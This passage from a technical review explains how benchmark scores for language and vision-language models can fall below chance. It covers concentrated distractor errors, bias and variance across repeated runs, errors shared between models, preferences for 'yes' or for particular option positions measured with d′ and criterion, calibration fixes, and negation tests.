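The two measures can disagree. Diener and colleagues compare a question whose 14 wrong answers split 11, 1, 1 and 1 with another whose 12 wrong answers split 7, 5, 0 and 0. The second question's errors are more concentrated by entropy, because students chose only two of its distractors (D′ is 1.97, against 2.13 for the first), but the first question's errors are more concentrated by Γ, because one distractor attracted most of them (0.59 against 0.43). They prefer entropy for planning lessons but accept that Γ is better for judging whether a single wrong answer dominates. That is usually what a researcher who suspects a lure wants to know. If theory predicts which distractor is the lure, that distractor's share of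 the errors is a more direct measure than entropy or Γ.

Diener and colleagues tried their method on a 47-question physics test with two groups of students in Botswana. They picked out seven questions that few students got right and on which the errors were highly concentrated. On average, about four-fifths of the wrong answers to these questions matched a previously documented misconception. The ranking of questions by concentration was similar in the two groups (rank correlation 0.78).

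High entropy does not prove guessing. In the same data, around 80% of the first group's errors on two neighbouring questions about an object reversing direction matched the same documented misconception. Yet D′/D was 0.68 on one question and 0.28 on the other, mainly because the misconception fitted several distractors on the first and only one on the second. Low entropy is also ambiguous, because a wrong answer key or a second defensible answer concentrates the errors too.

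Applying these measures to a model requires more than one answer per item, from repeated runs or from several models. The alternative is to classify distractors by type across items, as FlipSet does by always including the string as it appears from the camera's viewpoint among the distractors.

### Two tests of the distractors

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) used the direct approach with a benchmark of visual puzzles. In one task, models have to recognise a rotated shape. In another, they have to predict where the holes will be when a folded and punched sheet of paper is opened. Each item has four options, and one of the three distractors closely resembles the right answer. If the resemblance misled models, they should choose this distractor in more than a third of their errors.

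The models' errors did not significantly favour the similar distractor on either task. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, gave p = 0.44 for rotation and p = 0.52 for paper folding. An analysis that allowed for several models answering the same item gave the same result. People's errors did favour the similar distractor on paper folding (p = 0.014), though 30 people answering five questions each made only about 30 errors in total. The evidence that people favoured it on rotation was weaker (p = 0.073).

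Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models' errors spread roughly evenly over all the wrong options. However, their test only compared the similar distractor with the other two combined, so it could have missed a preference for one of those two. Pooling models can also hide opposite tendencies. On rotation, the similar distractor drew 27% of the errors made by LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 45% of those made by InternVL3.5, although differences of that size could be luck on so few items. The result is evidence against a preference for the similar distractor on two tasks where most models scored near chance. It cannot explain isolated low scores elsewhere in the benchmark, such as GPT-o3's 11.2% on a four-option task about continuing a moving pattern.

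*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite pattern. This benchmark is built from real conversations about counselling, emotional support and charity donations. In one task, respondents read part of a conversation and choose what a speaker believes, wants or feels. Three lay people answered each of 900 such questions, and their scores on the three kinds of conversation were between 24% and 32%. Chance was 25%, so these scores suggest guessing, but the wrong answers do not fit that explanation.

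On the 657 questions that at least two people got wrong, the average entropy was 0.083 on a scale where 0 means that everyone chose the same distractor and 1 means an even spread. Guessing would give an average of about 0.59 on these questions, not 1, because two or three guessers often choose the same distractor by chance. The observed average is far lower, so these people were almost certainly not guessing.

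Yadav and colleagues attribute the agreement to their distractors, which GPT-4o wrote to be confusing. A marking fault could also produce these figures. If the lay people usually chose the right content, but their screens showed the options in a different order from the answer key, they would agree with one another and still score about 25%. Such a fault is worth checking for because 11 of the 14 models scored above 75% on this task for every kind of conversation.

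In a second DialToM task, models see only a description of the speaker's mental state and must choose which of four excerpts came next in the conversation. Yadav and colleagues describe most models as scoring near or below chance, but some were far below it. GPT-4.1 got 8 of the 136 counselling items right (5.9%), a score so low that random guessing would produce it less than once in ten million attempts. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the distractors with excerpts from unrelated conversations, its score rose to 91.2%. Random guessing would average 25% with either set of distractors, so something about the original ones was drawing the model away from the correct answer.

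The cause of the low scores is less clear. The correct answer was always a real excerpt and GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers, so a preference for model-written text would be enough to cause very low scores. Errors in the answer key are a less likely explanation, at least for the counselling items, because a professional counsellor answered all 20 items in a sample correctly. One of the researchers got 80% of the same sample right.

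### Bias and variance over repeated runs

Running one model many times on the same item shows how much of its error is stable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much single answers scatter around that average. Their main analysis measures these distances with a quantity from information theory, but they got similar results with the Brier score, which is easier to follow. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. Let y be the list for the key, f the list for one run, and f̂ the average of f over all runs. Then:

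average of |y − f|² = |y − f̂|² + average of |f̂ − f|²

The first term on the right is bias² and the second is variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by the sum of the two terms. The table shows it for three invented respondents on one four-option item.

| Respondent | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the same distractor | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
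| Guesses every time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Is right three times in four, with scattered errors | 0.08 | 0.42 | 83% |

With any number of options, the random guesser's figure is 50%, not 100%, because its average answer is also far from the correct answer. A high value therefore indicates a model that is usually right but unreliable, and only a value near zero indicates an error that hardly ever changes.

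Hägele and colleagues ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, at least 30 times per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Question difficulty does not fully explain this, because among answers to the same question, the half with longer reasoning was more incoherent but similarly accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, so random error need not disappear as models improve.

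A stable error points to a lure only if researchers reordered the options between runs and recorded the answers by content.

The distinction also determines whether repetition helps. Averaging the answers from E runs divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. A majority vote can make a systematic error worse. If a model has a 40% chance of answering a two-option item correctly on each run, the majority of 101 runs will be correct only about 2% of the time.

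### Errors that models share

If several models follow the same lure, they should fail on the same items. Some overlap is inevitable, however, since two models that each get 70% of the items right will have some errors in common by luck. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, which measures the agreement beyond what the two accuracies predict. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, gives the formula:

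κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models that are each right 70% of the time, p_e is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If p_o is 0.79, κ is 0.5. κ averages 0 when errors are independent and equals 1 when both models get exactly the same items wrong. In *LAION-C*, κ between image models and people was between 0.15 and 0.45, so their errors overlapped more than expected by chance but were far from identical.

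*Beyond accuracy* notes that κ corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. If two models have accuracies of 90% and 60%, for example, κ cannot exceed 0.29. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ is undefined if both models are perfect and zero if only one is. It is also undefined if both models get everything wrong, so it cannot be used in the most extreme below-chance cases.

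More fundamentally, κ ignores which wrong answer each model gave. Two models may fail on the same items because those items are hard, even if both are guessing. The rate at which two models choose the same distractor when both are wrong is better evidence of a shared lure. With three distractors, guessing would produce a match one time in three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more agreement than that in some cases, including 97% for two related Llama models. Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, models that got a question wrong chose the same distractor 87% of the time.

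Response bias can also create shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models whether statements were true. If the models wrongly accept shares p_1 and p_2 of the false statements, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is:

shared error = p_1 × p_2 + ρ × √(p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2))

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of the false statements, independent errors would overlap on 0.5% of the statements, and the overlap could be at most 5%. When both models say "yes" often enough, some overlap is unavoidable. If one accepts 60% of the false statements and the other 70%, their errors must overlap on at least 30%, even if they share no misconception. In just over half of the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the two error rates added up to more than 100%.

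They also paired each statement with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A tendency to say "yes" would explain why a model accepts both statements, one of which must be false, but not why it accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

### Why consistency is not correctness

Researchers often have no answer key and use consistency as a substitute, assuming that errors are random and would vary. Systematic errors break that assumption. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams, along with three altered versions of each question. The altered versions reordered the options, paraphrased the question or added irrelevant text.

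The models were right on 94% of the questions where their consistency score was at least 0.8, and on 66% of the others. But 60% of all their errors were in the consistent group. On the multiple-choice questions, a score of 0.8 required the same answer to all four versions, because even one different answer lowers the score to 0.59. Stricter thresholds barely changed the results, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence of a structural problem. But on these questions no score between 0.59 and 1 is possible, so a threshold stricter than 0.8 selects the same answers.

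Checking one model against the other would not have caught all of these errors either. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 questions they had in common. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 45 errors of any kind. Shared errors also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was correct on each of 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

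Near-unanimous agreement on an answer marked wrong may instead mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same option that the key counted as wrong. In six of the seven, either the official answer was incorrect or more than one option was right.

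## Preferring a position, a label or "yes"

On a balanced yes/no test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%, as random guessing would on average, but it fails every item whose correct answer is "no". A weaker preference for "yes" raises the score on "yes" items and lowers it on "no" items. A researcher who tested only the "no" items would find a score far below chance and might look for a misunderstanding when the cause is the preference for "yes".

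### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a preference for one answer. It uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often the respondent says "yes" when the correct answer is "yes". The false-alarm rate, F, is how often the respondent says "yes" when the correct answer is "no". On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, accuracy is (H + 1 − F)/2.

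Suppose H is 0.9 and F is 0.8. The model gets 90% of the "yes" items right but only 20% of the "no" items, for an overall accuracy of 55%.

The theory assumes that each item gives the respondent some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the respondent says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence follows a normal distribution for each class of items, with the same spread but possibly different averages. Two numbers then describe the respondent:

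d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, and it is zero if the respondent says "yes" equally often to both classes. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, and it is negative for a preference for "yes" and positive for a preference for "no".

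In the example, d′ is about 0.44 and c is about −1.06. The table compares this model with three others on a balanced test.

| H | F | Total score | Score on "no" items | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.587 | 0.413 | 58.7% | 58.7% | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 55% | 20% | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 0 | −0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 45% | 10% | −0.44 | −1.06 |

The first two models are equally good at telling the classes apart. The preference for "yes" lowers the second model's overall score by less than four points, but it lowers the score on the "no" items by almost 39 points.

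The second and fourth models have the same criterion and both answer "yes" 85% of the time, so only d′ distinguishes them. The fourth model answers "yes" more often when "yes" is wrong than when it is right. No fixed preference can explain this, because a preference that ignores content makes H and F equal. A negative d′ therefore means that the answers depend on something in the items that leads the model toward the wrong answer.

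On a balanced test, d′ is negative exactly when the total is below 50%. This is not always true on an unbalanced test. If "no" were the answer to 80% of the items, the model with H = 0.9 and F = 0.8 would score only 34%. Its d′ would still be 0.44, so the low score comes from the preference for "yes" combined with the uneven answer key.

The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers in each class and 1 to the number of items in that class. A model that answers "yes" to all 500 items in a class then gets a rate of 0.999 and a z of 3.09.

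The same measures work for any two-option test if choosing the first option counts as saying "yes". *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether the theory suits language models by changing features of the prompt that should affect only the criterion. Changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16. A model's criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a preference for "yes" under one wording may be weaker or absent under another.

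### The competence floor

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found that many language models strongly preferred one answer. They gave 29 models 14,320 yes/no prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "she will probably be at the party" implies "she might be at the party", but the reverse doesn't hold. Each question also had a negated form, such as "Is it false that…?", which reverses the correct answer.

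This gives four groups of items, since an inference can be valid or invalid and a question can be plain or negated. "Yes" is correct for valid inferences in plain questions and invalid inferences in negated ones. "No" is correct for the other two groups. Hasan and colleagues averaged the accuracies of the two groups for each answer, and they call the lower of the two averages the competence floor:

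floor = min(accuracy on "yes" items, accuracy on "no" items)

A model that always gives the same answer gets 0, one that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570. Fifteen models preferred "yes" and 14 preferred "no".

Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest models, comes close to the worked example above. Its overall score of 54.8%, which might look like slight competence, comes from being right on 94% of the "yes" items and only 9.5% of the "no" items. These rates give a d′ of about 0.22 and a c of about −1.42.

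Negated questions are hard for language models, but most of the preference was present without them. When Hasan and colleagues recalculated the floor from the plain questions alone, ten models scored above 0.5 instead of nine, and the two versions of the floor had a correlation of 0.90.

A low floor, however, can result from either a strong preference or low sensitivity, so it doesn't show that a model can't tell valid inferences from invalid ones. Applying the formulas above to two of the models shows the difference.

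| Model | "Yes" items right | "No" items right | Floor | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.8% | 53.5% | 0.518 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 28.8% | 88.6% | 0.287 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Gemma 3 12B is one of the nine models with a floor above 0.5, although it barely distinguishes the two classes. Granite 3.2 8B distinguishes them better, but it answers "no" so often that its floor is far below 0.5. The floor is useful as a warning that a total may be misleading, but d′ is a better measure of how well a model distinguishes the classes.

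Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the results describe immediate answers. They also counted unclear replies as wrong. This makes little difference for most models, but DeepSeek-R1 7B gave unclear replies 61.5% of the time, so its floor of 0.001 doesn't mainly reflect a preference for one answer.

Vision-language models have often preferred "yes". *VaPR* (2025) found this in LLaVA and Qwen models on NaturalBench, whose questions come in pairs with opposite answers. After further training on examples of better and worse replies, the models said "no" more often than "yes", so training can reverse the preference as well as reduce it. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses a simpler measure than c, subtracting the share of items whose correct answer is "yes" from the share the model answers "yes".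 For the worked example, this gives 85% − 50%, or 35 points.

### Look-alike animals and negative d′

Almost every model has a negative d′ on one task in Bio-VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs of living things. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 18 vision-language models pairs of photographs side by side and asked whether both showed the same individual animal. The animals belonged to five species, and half of the pairs in each set showed the same individual.

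Rayeed and colleagues chose the pairs with DINOv2, a model that converts images into lists of numbers so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. They made three sets of 1,000 pairs for each species:

- In the easy set, photographs of the same animal look very similar and photographs of different animals look very different.
- In the random set, appearance played no part in the choice.
- In the hard set, photographs of the same animal look as different as possible, and the different animals are close look-alikes.

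The table shows the average d′ of the 18 models.

| Species | Easy | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale shark | 2.81 | 0.28 | −0.91 |
| Spotted hyena | 1.74 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Grevy's zebra | 1.35 | 0.39 | −0.60 |
| Leopard | 1.28 | 0.52 | −0.19 |
| Beluga whale | 0.51 | 0.38 | −0.76 |

The average d′ was negative for all five species in the hard set. Of the 18 models, 17 had a negative d′ on that set, and the other answered "yes" to every pair. Most models were also biased toward "yes", more strongly on the hard pairs, but that bias alone would have left d′ at zero.

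The choice of pairs explains the change of sign. A model that answers "yes" when two animals look alike will usually be right on the easy pairs and wrong on the hard ones. On the hard pairs, DINOv2's similarity score is higher for a random same-animal pair than for a random different-animal pair at most 11% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative score. MegaDescriptor, a specialised system for recognising individual animals, fails in the same way, with 90% of the easy zebra pairs right but only 32% of the hard ones. Its errors can't come from hiding correct answers, because it only compares a similarity score with a threshold.

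The hard pairs were selected by appearance, unlike the items in a benchmark that keeps whatever the tested models happened to get wrong. Random guessing would therefore still have an expected accuracy of 50% on these pairs. The negative d′ shows that the models respond to resemblance, but not that they recognised the individuals.

Rayeed and colleagues also argue that d′ changes sign between the random and hard sets but stays about the same size. This is true of the four models they list, including InternVL3-8B, which went from 0.68 to −0.74, but not of Phi-3.5-Vision, which went from 0.56 to −0.93, or Qwen3-VL-30B, which went from 0.52 to −0.25. There is no reason to expect equal sizes, since the size in the hard set depends on how extreme the chosen pairs are.

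The beluga results suggest that the models use more than resemblance as DINOv2 measures it. In the random beluga set, DINOv2 scores photographs of different animals as more similar than photographs of the same animal, so following its scores would give a negative d′, but the models averaged 0.38. They may have used some of the scars that distinguish belugas, or a different kind of resemblance.

### Detecting a preference for a position or a label

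When a question has more than two options, a model may prefer a position, such as the first, or a label, such as "A". Researchers have four main ways to detect this.

The quickest check is to count how often the model gives each answer. *PageRecall* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about scientific papers, found that the system had chosen A, B, C and D 8, 8, 12 and 22 times on 50 questions. Its accuracy of 84% had not revealed a problem. However, such counts are hard to interpret without the answer key. The system made only eight errors, so D must have been correct at least 14 of the 22 times it was chosen, and part of the imbalance came from the test. Uneven keys are a particular risk when a model wrote the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that most models tended to put the correct answer to mathematics questions under "A".

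Moving the correct answer removes this uncertainty. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the correct answer under A for every question, then under B, and so on, and compares the scores. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions and picks A for the rest. It scores 100% when the correct answer is always A and 40% when the correct answer is always B, C or D. It averages 55%, the same as a model that can answer 40% and guesses evenly among the options for the rest.

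*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) divides the lowest of these scores by the highest, so 1 means no preference and values near 0 mean a strong one. On questions about where objects are in a picture, LLaVA-family models got between 0.33 and 0.67 and always did best when the first option was correct. Qwen models got at least 0.85.

Reordering the answers while the labels stay fixed can't separate a preference for the first position from a preference for "A", because A is always first. Researchers can separate the two by reversing the labels, so that the list runs D, C, B, A. The table shows what a model with a single strong preference would do.

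| Preference | Options moved, labels in the usual order | Labels reversed, options left in place |
|---|---|---|
| First position | Always "A" | Always "D" |
| Label "A" | Always "A" | "A", now in last place |
| A particular content | Follows the content to its new label | Same content, new label |

In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) asked models to match a photograph of a bird, car or other subject to a written description, and used reversed labels to test for bias. They varied the difficulty by making the wrong descriptions more or less similar to the right one. On easy questions, the models chose the four labels about equally often. On hard questions about birds, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as it was correct, even when "A" came last, so it preferred the label itself. Qwen2.5-VL-3B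 chose "D" too often on hard questions when "D" came first, which suggests that position affected its choice.

The increase with difficulty makes sense if models fall back on a preference when they can't determine the answer from the content. An easy test can therefore miss the preference. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests by Tamba of four models in which position preferences were statistically detectable only when accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%.

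The last method is to remove the content, so that only the preference remains. Atabuzzaman and colleagues used questions with no meaningful content, and *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) replaced the images with plain grey ones. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, 50 times for each of 200 tasks. Scores ranged from 0 for always choosing the same option to 1 for an even spread. On the English tasks with images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.068 and Grok 4 Fast 0.682.

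Those tasks also offered choices between colours, shapes and numbers, so an uneven spread of answers may reflect a preference for particular options rather than positions. Asking each question with the options in both orders helps to distinguish these preferences. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) did this with questions that made models choose between demographic groups without enough information to decide. Strong preferences for particular groups remained when both orders were weighted equally, even when the models' responses described the choice as random.

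### How much option order matters

Two 2024 papers made the problem widely known. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options changed language models' performance by 13% to 75%, according to the summary in *GYROval*. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Chujie Zheng and colleagues traced much of the effect to the option labels and proposed a correction called PriDe.

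More recent results show that the problem persists in models that accept images. *Choosing 'Right' from Wrong* (Zeno, Jedidi and Gomez, 2025) found it in multimodal models choosing the caption that correctly described a spatial arrangement. Zhang tested seven small open models that answered without reasoning first. Reversing the order of the options changed between 3.5% and 36% of their answers on most datasets, and between 30% and 45% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5, with five kinds of reordering. More capable models changed their answers less, but even the best one changed its answer on 13.4% of trials.

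These percentages are known as flip rates. A high flip rate doesn't prove that a model prefers any position, because a model that guesses independently among four options will change its answer 75% of the time. The rate also rises with the number of orders tried. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) used ten orders for questions about videos, and the answers to about half of the four-option questions changed at least once.

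Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show exactly how flips and preferences combine. They ask each question once in every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under each letter. If a model sticks to the same content, its answers to that question fall once on each letter. Only the questions on which it changes its mind can make the overall letter counts uneven, which leads to a simple formula:

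unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

Here unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares, and positional skew is the same measure for only the questions that flip. Suppose one model flips on 20% of four-option questions and always answers "A" on those. Another flips on 80% of questions and answers "A" on about 44% of those, dividing the rest equally among the other letters. Both answer "A" 40% of the time overall and have an unevenness of 0.087, even though option order affects 20% of the first model's answers and 80% of the second's.

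### What averaging and calibration correct

The simplest way to use several option orders is to average their scores. This balances the answer key but hides the model's preference, as any balanced test does. *Maya a1* (2026) points out that average accuracy can also hide changes in individual decisions. Zhang cites results on video questions where between 41% and 66% of the answers changed with the option order, while the score moved by at most 5.8 points.

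Researchers can also present the same item with its options in different orders and combine the model's answers into one. Suppose that, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the model's log-probability for each option is the sum of u, for the option's content, and b, for its position. Across a full set of rotations, every option occupies every position once. Each option's average log-probability is therefore its own u plus the same average of b, so position no longer affects which option has the highest average. Averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms doesn't cancel the effect of position exactly.

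In practice, the two parts don't simply add up, but Zhang found that the method still raised accuracy in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The clearest loss was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images whose options are always the same ten land types in the same order. One model's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.5%, though the fall was no longer clear after allowing for the small number of land types. Because "pasture" is always sixth, a preference for it can't be told apart from a preference for the sixth position.

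A version that takes less compute uses only the original order and its reverse. With four options, each option appears under A and D or under B and C. This cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer positions over the inner ones.

Combining answers can also make an answer that used to vary look like a firm mistake. Ok and colleagues tested the reversal method on 41 language models and found that it removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. But the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points. In most of the new cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other. A researcher looking for lures should therefore examine the separate answers before combining them.

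Calibration estimates how strongly a model favours each label whatever the content, then divides the label's probability by that estimate. PriDe makes the estimate by reordering the options on a small sample of questions. Ok and colleagues found that PriDe hardly changed the flip rate but made the flipped answers less uneven. A model's score had varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter was correct. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points and the reversal method to 8.2. Calibration needs the probability of every option. *GYROval* notes that commercial services rarely provide these probabilities, so reordering is often the only choice.

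The estimate must also measure a preference, not knowledge. In one set of everyday questions about images, Zhang found that the answers models favoured overall were also the ones most often correct, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86, so dividing by this estimate removed useful information and slightly lowered accuracy. Estimates from grey images raised one model's accuracy on the satellite images by 10.5 points, because the model chose "brushland" too often with or without a real image. They made results worse where a model's preferences with grey images differed from its preferences with real ones.

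For yes/no questions, ideal calibration would move the criterion to zero and leave d′ unchanged. The model with H = 0.9 and F = 0.8 would then score about 59% on both classes, up from 20% on the "no" items. A model with a negative d′ would stay below chance after the same correction. InternVL3-8B had a d′ of −0.74 on the hard animal pairs, so without any preference for "yes" it would still get about 36% of each class right.

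## Negation tests: answering as if "not" were absent

In negation tests, a lure can push a score below chance because adding "not" makes a normally helpful association produce errors consistently. A model that associates Spain with Madrid will correctly answer "What is the capital of Spain?" If the question becomes "Which of these is not the capital of Spain, Madrid or Seville?", the same association favors Madrid, which is now the wrong answer.

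Negation also makes a model's likely wrong answer easy to predict. If the model ignores "not", it should repeat its answer to the original question.

### The mixture formula

Take a set of two-choice questions, and add "not" to each so that the other option becomes correct. Let q be a model's accuracy on the original questions, and let n be the share of items on which it registers the negation, meaning that it switches to the option it would otherwise have rejected. On the remaining items it answers as if "not" were absent. There are then two ways to get a negated question right:

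- The model registers the negation and would have got the original question right. This happens on a share n × q of the items.
- The model ignores the negation and would have got the original question wrong, so its two mistakes cancel out. This happens on a share (1 − n) × (1 − q).

Its accuracy on the negated questions, s, is the sum of the two:

s = nq + (1 − n)(1 − q)

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) used this formula in *Beyond Positive Scaling* to simulate how scores on negated questions change as models improve. The table shows s for some values of q and n.

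| Share registered (n) | q = 60% | q = 80% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 100% |

In the top two rows, scores fall from left to right. A model that usually ignores "not" does worse the more it knows, because knowing the original answer makes it more likely to choose the option that is now wrong. The same formula can be written as:

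2s − 1 = (2n − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose a model answers two-choice questions correctly with probability q and, independently, takes an added "not" into account with probability n. Its chance-adjusted accuracy is 2q − 1 without "not" and (2q − 1)(2n − 1) with it. When n is below one half, the factor 2n − 1 is negative, so a model that scores above chance without "not" scores below chance with it.

Solving for n gives an estimate from two published scores:

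n = (s + q − 1)/(2q − 1)

The estimate is useless when q is close to 50%, since reversing a random answer gives another random answer. An n near 50% is also ambiguous, because the model may process the negation on half of the items, or the word "not" may disrupt it so much that it answers all of them at random.

### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

Larger language models usually score higher. In inverse scaling, scores fall as models grow, and in U-shaped scaling, they fall and then recover. The mixture formula can produce both patterns. Each point a model gains on the original questions changes its negated score by 2n − 1 points. With n fixed at 0.1, an improvement from 60% to 90% on the original questions lowers the negated score from 42% to 18%. If n later rises above one half, the negated score recovers and the curve is U-shaped.

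In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize invited people to submit tasks on which larger models did worse, and offered prizes of $5,000 to $100,000. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), entrants had to provide a dataset, a reason why the task mattered, and plots of the scores of GPT-3 models of different sizes. NeQA, the negation test that Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues describe, was one of the four tasks that showed inverse scaling in the first round.

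NeQA has 1,718 two-choice questions, with the correct answers split evenly between A and B. Some come from an existing set of negated facts, and others are science questions negated using simple rules. For example, "Pushing on a pedal is an example of" became "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of", which changed the correct answer from "force" to "speed". The main experiments used 100 questions from groups on which larger models clearly did better before the negation. That choice makes inverse scaling easier to see, so the results don't show how common it is.

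The table gives results for a series of GPT-3 models with extra training on human preferences. The values of n come from applying the formula to the two scores.

| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | 47% | 53% | – |
| Curie | 51% | 48% | – |
| Davinci | 88% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Davinci v2 | 94% | 56% | 0.57 |
| Davinci v3 | 95% | 71% | 0.73 |

Babbage and Curie scored near chance on the original questions, so adding "not" made no difference to their scores. Davinci answered most of the original questions correctly but usually gave the same answers after "not" was added, so it scored far below chance on the negated questions. Its later versions, v2 and v3, answered slightly more of the original questions correctly and changed their answers more often when "not" was added. Better training may explain their higher scores on the negated questions as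 well as size does.

The negated score depended as much on the prompt as on the model. When the researchers showed Davinci solved examples first, its score fell from 31% to 9%, close to the 12% it would get by ignoring every "not". When the examples also included written reasoning, the score rose to 89%.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues also measured negation understanding directly, by asking models to tell original questions from negated ones. Davinci was right 51% of the time, v2 95% and v3 99%. If these figures are converted into values of n, the formula predicts negated scores of about 14%, 85% and 93%. The real scores were 31%, 56% and 71%. They rise across the three models as predicted, but the values are well off, which fits the paper's more modest aim of explaining trends. The gap for v2 and v3 also suggests that recognising a negated question is easier than answering one.

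### Negated questions about images

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on vision-language models in *NegVQA*. They started with 9,018 four-choice questions about images and had GPT-4o add a negation wherever that made sense, which left 7,379. "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" They kept the original correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, then swapped which one counted as correct. They used only two options because three of the original four would correctly answer the negated question.

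At least nine of the 20 models scored below 50% on the negated questions. Faulty questions can't account for this, since a manual check of 100 negated questions found that 97 were sound. People who answered 100 of the questions got 89 right, and mostly missed those that needed specialist knowledge. The table applies the formula to some of the models.

| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | n |
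|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 55.3% | 28.9% | below 0 |
| Molmo-1B | 80.7% | 32.2% | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 0.30 |
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8% | 55.7% | 0.58 |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6% | 50.3% | 0.50 |
| Cambrian-34B | 87.4% | 59.9% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 0.83 |

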